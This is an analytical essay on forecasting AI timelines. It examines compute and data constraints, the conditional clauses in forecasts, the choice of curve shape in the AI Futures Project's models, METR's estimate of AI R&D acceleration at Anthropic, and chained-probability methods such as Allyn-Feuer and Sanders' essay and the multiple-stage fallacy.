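Customers currently want more than AI companies can supply. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand that spring, and paying users hit limits and outages. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from three cloud companies, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both may be right if lenders favour the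 developers with the fastest-growing revenue over the smaller firms that build for them.

Local opposition shows up in these growth rates only once it stops a project. Two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant and tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs. A forecaster who extends the electricity trend assumes that utilities, regulators and neighbours will keep agreeing to projects even when they are several times larger.

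Chip export controls matter most for forecasts about particular countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Such controls may make a forecast of when the first Chinese system will reach a milestone wrong without affecting a forecast for the first system anywhere.

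Data is harder to judge. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* projects that developers will use up public human-written text before 2030, perhaps before 2027. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that it will run out sooner than most estimates, because newer model designs need far more text for their size. Developers can instead train on material generated by models, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming. If that becomes the main source of new data, a trend in software skills may continue while progress in work that is harder to check falls behind.

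The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold every five years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for staff and computing power, and this alone made its forecast date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers about a year later.

Forecasts that an input will run out also need checking against what happened. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected that progress would have to rely somewhat less on increases in computing power, and that researchers would probably move towards more specialised methods. Instead, the computing power used for training has kept growing fivefold a year, and most of the growth has gone into general-purpose models.

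### Events that interrupt the trend

*AI in 2030* names regulation, an economic downturn and war as events that could disrupt investment, but gives no probability for any of them. How much such an event delays a forecast milestone depends on which input it affects and how far off the forecast date is.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started on most of the large sites they will use in 2027. If a financial crisis stopped all new projects now, growth in computing power would slow mainly from 2029. This would hardly change a forecast for 2027, but it could delay developments forecast for 2032 by years.

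A war that closed the factories in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would have a faster effect. Data centres now under construction would lack chips, although companies could keep using the ones they already had. A law against training larger models would take effect at once, however many chips a company owned.

### Two clauses that exclude interruptions

Some forecasters say which interruptions they have left out. The large surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 ask respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to take over all AI research would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", in the words that thezvi quotes. The clauses sound alike but leave out different things:

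| Event | Survey clause | AI Futures Project's clause |
|---|---|---|
| World war or a very deadly pandemic | Left out | Still part of the forecast |
| Financial crisis that halts data-centre building | Probably left out | Still part of the forecast |
| Treaty that stops the training of larger models | Unclear | Left out |
| Law that adds a few months of safety testing | Probably still part of the forecast | Depends on what "substantial" means |

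It is unclear whether the survey's condition covers the treaty, because the treaty would leave most of science untouched and a respondent who favours a pause might not call it negative. Two researchers with the same beliefs could therefore give different dates. The AI Futures Project's clause is narrower, so its forecasters still have to allow for wars, crashes and chip shortages.

People easily leave out the clauses when they repeat the dates. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the November forecast, wrote on social media that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027, but didn't mention the condition. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had likewise given the 2023 survey's medians, 2047 and 2116 for two definitions of the milestone, without the clause about disruption. It listed them near an estimate of 50% by 2030 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Forecasts on such sites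 normally have to allow for wars and pauses. Allowing for them in the survey would make its dates even later, so the comparison understates how far apart the two groups are.

News reports shorten forecasts further. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) says that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, with no room for a condition. Omitting the condition matters little here, since "may" is true even if a pause is fairly likely. It would matter much more if the headline said "will probably".

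Leaving out assumptions can also make a revised forecast look like news about AI itself. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the group's scenario. It did not mention that most of the change came from improvements to the forecasting model, including the lower projections for computing power and staff.

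### Forecasts that change their own conditions

Popper also pointed out that a prediction about society can change the event it predicts, which he called the "Oedipus effect". In his example, someone predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Everyone who believes it sells on the third day, so prices fall a day early and the prediction is wrong.

The AI Futures Project's forecast could defeat itself in this way, and the group would be glad if it did. In the same update, the group called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. It had already published proposals in August 2026 for slowing American developers, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. If governments act because they believe the forecast, its condition will not be met. The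 milestone might then not arrive in 2027, but that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

A forecaster who wants to give an unconditional probability has to allow for the reaction to it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough action to take three points off the chance. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 42%, so the forecast would be too high. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, the true chance becomes:

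0.6 − 0.3p

This equals p when p is about 46%, so that is the only forecast that stays correct after people have read it. Nobody knows how strongly people will react, so forecasters have good reason to make their forecasts conditional on no slowdown and to give the chance of a slowdown separately.

People may also react by speeding AI up. *AI in 2030* argues that better AI will justify more investment, which will pay for better AI. Investors who believe such a forecast help make it come true, but if they lose confidence, both spending and progress can falter. Governments could respond to a forecast of an early date by racing each other, as Vinge expected.

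This gives some forecasters a motive to skew their dates. An early date helps people who want a pause, because it makes the danger look urgent, and it also helps companies trying to raise money. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published later dates that made a pause look less urgent, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that it skews its own forecasts.

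## Assumptions about the shape of the curve and what it measures

Even if money, chips and electricity keep growing, a forecast date can be wrong by years because the forecaster fitted the wrong kind of curve or used data that don't measure the ability the milestone requires. The assumptions about the curve's shape and what the data measure are easy to miss because forecasters make them by choosing a formula and a chart.

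### Three curves through the same data

A forecaster who extrapolates a time horizon exponentially assumes that every future doubling will take as long as the past ones did. Each doubling could instead take less time than the last, which forecasters call superexponential growth, or growth could slow as it nears a ceiling. It is often impossible to tell from past data which of these is happening.

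Suppose that over 20 months the best model's 80% time horizon rises from 15 minutes to 4 hours, or four doublings. At least three curves fit:

- exponential growth, in which each doubling takes five months
- superexponential growth, in which the first doubling takes 5.8 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before
- an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 40 hours, or one working week

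| | Exponential | Superexponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Month 5 | 30 min | 27 min | 31 min |
| Month 10 | 60 min | 52 min | 62 min |
| Month 15 | 120 min | 107 min | 123 min |
| Month 20 | 240 min | 240 min | 240 min |
| Further wait for one working month (167 hours) | 27 months | 17 months | Never |
| Further wait for one working year (2,000 hours) | 45 months | 23 months | Never |
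| Further wait for three working years (6,000 hours) | 53 months | 26 months | Never |

Up to month 20, the exponential and superexponential curves are within 20% of each other. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was far less precise than that, so measurements like it could not distinguish the curves. If month 20 is January 2026, the exponential curve reaches one working year in October 2029 and the superexponential curve in December 2027.

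The superexponential curve also has a latest possible date. After month 20 the next doubling takes 3.8 months, the one after that 3.4, and so on, and even infinitely many doublings take only 38 months:

3.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 38

The curve's formula gives an infinite time horizon at about March 2029, so every target, however demanding, is reached before then. A forecaster who chooses this curve has therefore ruled out later dates before deciding what the milestone requires.

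### Evidence about the shape

The main argument for a superexponential curve is theoretical. The AI Futures Project reasons that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such an AI is coming, the curve has to steepen at some point, but the argument doesn't establish when, and the curve could stay exponential for another decade first. The argument also assumes that such an AI will exist, which is close to what the forecast is meant to establish.

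The growth rate of a total can also rise when none of its parts is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold. Someone who fitted a superexponential curve to the total would soon project growth above tenfold a year, which neither company's trend supports.

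Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later data, mainly over the next six months. Progress on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, had sped up compared with a single steady trend from 2023. The best fit overall was a pair of steady trends, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning trend two to three times as steep. On each measure, several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate.

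This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence of the curve's shape over several years, because curves that agree for six months can be far apart after three years. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test could not have identified an S-shaped curve.

The fourth measure, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking the benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not recently focused their training on these conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

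### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model allows the curve to bend upward or downward. It forecasts in three stages how AI takes over AI research, and runs many simulations with different parameter values. The group says that data supports only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon such an AI would need. It then slows the trend as growth in computing power and staff slows, and speeds it up as AI begins to help with research. With the group's preferred settings, each doubling of the horizon is also easier than the last.

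The result depends heavily on that last setting. With Daniel Kokotajlo's values, the automated coder arrives in 2029 if the time horizon grows superexponentially and in 2034 if it grows exponentially. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time seen in recent models, about four months, gives 2030.

The required time horizon matters about as much. Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. That is a 1,200-fold range, or about ten doublings, which take almost three and a half years at four months each. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.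 METR's data supported the change in doubling time, but the change in the requirement was a personal judgement.

In August 2026 the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecaster extrapolates uplift minus one. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method avoids choosing a required time horizon. But he thought current uplift could be as low as 1.04, which would add nearly two years to the forecast.

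The second stage runs from the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. To get there, AI has to improve at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The length of this stage depends on:

- how far automated coding speeds up research when computing power for experiments is scarce
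- how good AI's research taste already is when the automated coder arrives
- how quickly it improves after that

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and better AI finds further improvements faster. But new ideas also get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The group measures this by dividing the time it takes AI's contribution to the speed of research to double by the time the previous doubling took. If the ratio is below 1, progress accelerates even without more computing power.

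If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take 33 months. At a ratio of 1.2, they take more than seven years. The group's earlier model used a ratio of about 0.7. In the newer model, the median case has a ratio of 1.2 when improving research taste is the only source of progress, but the ratio is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Progress in the model is faster than these ratios suggest because companies also keep adding computing power. Some simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until companies add more computing power.

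### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The group's earlier model accompanied the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. A critic who writes as titotal objected that the model assumed faster-than-exponential growth, so an early date came largely from the choice of curve.

Suppose the best model's 80% time horizon in January 2026 was 14 seconds instead of 4 hours, about a thousand times shorter, and the curves above were otherwise unchanged. A horizon of three working years would arrive 50 months later on the exponential curve, but only eight months later on the superexponential one. The measured ability of current AI therefore hardly affects the date on the superexponential curve, which makes that forecast difficult to correct with data.

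The group kept the superexponential curve as its preferred setting, for the theoretical reason given above, but users of the newer model can switch to an exponential or slower curve. It also reported other mistakes in the old model that it considered more important. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

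With Eli Lifland's median values and superexponential growth, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder, in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. The smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone accounts for about two of the five years. New estimates for the time-horizon trend, slower growth in computing power and staff, and an allowance for the computing power that experiments need each added about a year.

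These corrections did not make the result less dependent on the shape of the curve. In the old model, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the superhuman coder by 20 months, to September 2028. In the new one, the same switch delays Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder by five years. The two delays are not strictly comparable because the milestones and parameter values differ, but titotal's objection still applies to the new model. Letting users change the shape at least makes the assumption visible.

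### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Early in 2026, some forecasters expected progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast trend would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Kokotajlo also thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

The opposite seems to have happened at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

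Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration comes from the low starting point.

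The shape of the curve also depends on whether it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Including them makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that one can argue this using only public models. *Over eight months of progress in two* considered whether the jump came from an unusually large training run, in which case progress might slow again. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

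METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

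The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano put more weight on spending and other inputs. As Naam summarises their work in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in these inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR has ruled out only training compute as an explanation, so extra staff, data or computing power for experiments could still explain part of the acceleration. METR also acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The two explanations overlap because running AI agents on research costs money. The same dollar can count as higher spending in one analysis and as a contribution from AI in the other.

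The forecast depends on why progress sped up. If AI is speeding up research, better models will speed it up further and the curve will keep steepening unless something else holds it back. If the cause is extra spending, the faster pace will last only if spending keeps rising fast enough. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

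### From faster progress to a date

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone had increased the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's values.

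They then calculated dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

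That date needs the most caution. It depends not only on the measured speed-up but also on AI's research taste, which in a typical simulation that passes the filter already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. The date also moves later if the simulations must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. When something happens that had a probability of less than 4% in a model, the model itself may be wrong, and the simulations that happen to match may then be a poor guide to the following year. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

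The other methods avoid this problem but share much of their evidence, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasts would be. thezvi thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam, writing in November 2026, questions what these curves measure. Google and OpenAI have published success rates for AI on the work of their own staff. For 80% success, Naam puts the time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

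Naam estimated those benchmark figures from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% time horizon. On METR's own chart, the 80% time horizon reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Compared with that figure, the gaps are about 27-fold at Google and 15-fold at OpenAI, though these are somewhat understated if the companies used more capable models later in the year.

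Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. This matters a great deal at an 80% success rate, because if one task in five were impossible, even the most capable AI could not reliably score above 80%, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero.

Drawing a METR-style curve through OpenAI's October success rates on longer tasks (46% at two to four hours and 35% at four to eight) gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be 26 minutes, and if a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. These estimates are crude because they extrapolate from two points to much shorter tasks. But they support Naam's view that such adjustments do not close the gap, since nine hours is still about 12 times as long as 44 minutes.

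Part of the gap comes from whose time the estimates use. Naam says an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR measures. If the companies' estimates reflect how long their own experts would need, adjusting for this difference could reduce gaps of 33- and 41-fold to three- or fourfold. At four months per doubling, the remaining gap equals seven or eight months of progress. But ten is the upper end of the range, and the correction is probably smaller for many tasks.

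Kokotajlo points out that another problem with METR's timings is that more skilled people seem to have done the longer tasks. Their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they should, so the trend may understate how quickly AI has improved. The curve-fitting can also lower a model's time horizon when the model gets better at some tasks. He guesses that neither problem makes much difference in practice.

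Forecasters can also allow for a steady gap when they set the requirement. Someone who thinks an automated coder must handle month-long projects, but requires a benchmark horizon of three years, has allowed for a 36-fold gap. Kokotajlo's later requirement of one year would allow for only a 12-fold gap. He did not say he chose either number this way, but the example shows that a large gap does not by itself make a benchmark useless for dating a milestone.

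Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. But OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks, of two to four hours, doubled between March and October. If success rates fell equally steeply with task length in both months, the time horizon doubled 2.3 times in seven months, or about once every three months, which is as fast as METR's recent trend.

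Both findings could be correct if most of the improvement came before June, or if AI improved more on long tasks than on the short ones that determine the 80% horizon.

Anthropic's results are also evidence against a general widening. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Without the lengths of those tasks, we cannot plot this result on the same chart as OpenAI's, but it suggests that progress on messy work can also be quick.

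AI with a short time horizon can also have a large effect on research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and contributes little fully autonomously. A researcher can give an agent several tasks, discard the failures and keep the rest, so an agent can be useful even if it succeeds much less than 80% of the time. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts that convert a time horizon directly into a date when AI will replace researchers than to METR's finding that research has sped up.

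But METR notes that it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the capabilities index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI likewise warns that the speed-up it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to other work. A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose worthwhile questions and judge unclear results without a person to correct it, and faster progress on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence of that ability.

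Simple measures of output have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A forecast that treated it as an eightfold productivity gain would start its extrapolation far too high.

Better measurements would also help determine the curve's shape, but they get more expensive as AI improves. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would largely give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time. Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a 12-hour horizon was already close to the most METR could measure. METR has since added much longer tasks. In the example of the three curves, ten months after the last data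 point, the superexponential curve reaches 30 hours, the exponential 16 and the S-shaped 13. METR will need enough of the longer tasks to distinguish 13 hours from 30.

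## Putting probabilities on the conditions

A forecaster who gives a date "barring a slowdown" leaves out how likely a slowdown is and what would happen if there were one. The law of total probability combines the two cases into a single forecast. For an event E and a condition C:

P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × P(not C)

P(E|C) is the probability of E if C holds. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by some date if there is no slowdown and a 20% chance if there is one, and puts the chance of no slowdown at 70%. Then:

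0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

The unconditional forecast is 48%. Someone who accepts the 60% forecast without a slowdown and the 20% forecast with one, but thinks a slowdown has only a 10% chance, gets 56%. Someone who gives a slowdown a 60% chance gets 36%. The gap between these two people comes entirely from their different views about politics, though it looks like a disagreement about AI.

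It is easy to forget the second term, which would leave 42%. That is correct only if the milestone cannot arrive when the condition fails. If a forecaster lists several conditions that are all necessary, and that together are enough, the second terms vanish and the formula becomes a chain:

P(E) = P(C₁) × P(C₂|C₁) × P(C₃|C₁ and C₂) × …

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses such a chain. It was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges had put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean at most $25 an hour, with the systems already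 in use on a large scale.

Each probability below assumes that the conditions above it hold:

| Condition | By 2043 | Running product | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
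| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

The product is 0.4% for 2043 and 41% for 2100. Most of the reduction for 2043 comes from the five technical conditions, which have a 1.1% chance of all holding. The other five have a 38% chance.

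The lowest number, 16%, comes from an estimate of the brain's computing power. At 2023 prices, matching it would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall about 100,000-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to cut costs by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest had to come from AGI needing far less computation than a brain, and they spread their probability evenly over ten possible amounts, from 100,000 times less to 100,000 times more. Four borderline combinations in their table cost almost exactly $25 an hour, and they count these as too expensive. Counting them as cheap enough would raise the 16% to 25%.

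### What has happened to the conditions since 2023

Progress on algorithms has been much faster than the essay suggested. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something fundamental was missing, and cited GPT-4's unreliability. Within three years, the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was about 180 times GPT-4's. The change surprised practitioners too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

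The second condition comes from the worry that AI would have to learn a job as people do, one attempt after another over many years. That worry has proved wrong for programming, because companies can train a model on huge numbers of attempts in parallel. It may still apply to work where each attempt happens in the physical world.

Chips have also improved faster than expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured a 27% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which would compound to a factor of 36 over 15 years. Epoch AI puts the gain since 2023 at 49% a year, which would compound to a factor of about 400 if it lasted 15 years.

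Chip production has grown very quickly too. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), though other Epoch AI estimates are nearer 2.3-fold. Better chips account for part of this growth, and the rest implies that spending on chips has grown by very roughly 55% to 120% a year. In one of the essay's more demanding cases, AGI needs 100 million wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, so production would have to grow 58% a year for 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave that a 10% chance. Recent growth has been about that fast or faster, but it has lasted only a few years, and money may run short long before 2038.

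Robot production is much further behind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the world might need 40 million robots a year for AGI to do a tenth of human work, and nobody makes anywhere near that many capable robots.

No regulation, war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI in the past three and a half years, but that is weak evidence about the next sixteen. The essay's figures imply a 60% chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemic and depression until 2043. If the risk is constant over time, the chance of avoiding such derailment for the rest of the period is now about 66%.

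Suppose a reader uses the 66% and raises algorithms to 90%, fast learning to 80%, running costs to 40%, and chips and power to 60%, leaving the other probabilities unchanged. The product is about 4%. That is ten times the original estimate but still well below the judges' range, which means much of the disagreement must be about the method.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given each a 50% chance. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to illustrate the general mistake of dividing an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a misleadingly small number. Ten stages at 60% each, for example, multiply to 0.6%.

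One risk in multiplying stage probabilities is that people give each stage too low a probability, because 90% sounds overconfident and 60% sounds modest. Small differences compound quickly. Ten stages at 80% each give an overall probability of 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without the markets, both estimates might have seemed overconfident.

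People also forget to condition on the earlier stages, which Yudkowsky considers the most important error, according to the passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the sixth is no longer an even bet. To see how much this matters, suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of ten stages has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Before anything happens, every stage has a 60% chance. But the probability that all ten succeed is:

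0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

This is about 50 times the 0.6% obtained by multiplying the unconditional probabilities. A single success raises the chance of the next stage succeeding from 60% to 80%, because it makes the easy case more likely.

Finally, a chain leaves out other routes to the same result. If three of the ten 60% stages are unnecessary, the product rises from 0.6% to 2.8%. If all ten are necessary but each has a backup that works half the time when the first approach fails, each stage has an 80% chance and the product is 11%.

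Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that they avoided Silver's mistake. They chose broad conditions that allow for many kinds of AGI, and they adjusted later probabilities for success at the earlier stages. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world and face a higher risk of war. They also point to their 41% for 2100, which does show that the method can produce high probabilities. But a method that works when there is plenty of time may still be unreliable for a short deadline.

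A commenter on the forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, reduce the number of chips that AGI needs. The commenter compared the essay's estimate to calculating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above its own average. That method gives about 3%, but the right answer is 50%. Sanders replied that the comparison ignored the essay's use of conditional probabilities. The commenter also conceded that the essay combines algorithms and chips when it estimates running costs.

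Timing is a bigger problem for the estimate. In the forum discussion, Sanders agreed that slow learning would be no obstacle if AGI already existed, and that it matters more the later AGI arrives. The essay also assumes that if AGI comes by 2043, it will probably come in the last few years, and advises readers who expect it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks. An early breakthrough in algorithms would therefore make several later conditions more likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a breakthrough by 2030, and that each of the other nine conditions then has an 85% chance. That case alone adds almost 6% to the total probability, about 14 times the essay's estimate. The 85% is only a guess, but multiplying a single average probability for each condition cannot represent this possibility.

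### The cost of leaving conditions out

Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, and a forecaster who lists no conditions can make the opposite mistake of overestimating. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its own parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but also adds something that could turn out to be false. If a milestone needs eight things that each have a 90% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 43%, but someone who thinks of only three of them gets 73%.

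*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that listing alternative routes to an event can also mislead. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each is 3%, that falls to 26%. People who are reluctant to give very low probabilities will therefore overestimate events with many possible causes. Avoiding high probabilities similarly leads people to underestimate events with many requirements.

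A forecaster can guard against both errors by making a direct estimate before multiplying. If the two answers are far apart, one of them is wrong, and comparing them should help find the faulty step.

### Conditional trees

A long list of conditions is of little use if most of them barely affect the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find the ones that matter. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the risk of human extinction from AI. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, with the probability of a final outcome at the end of each branch.

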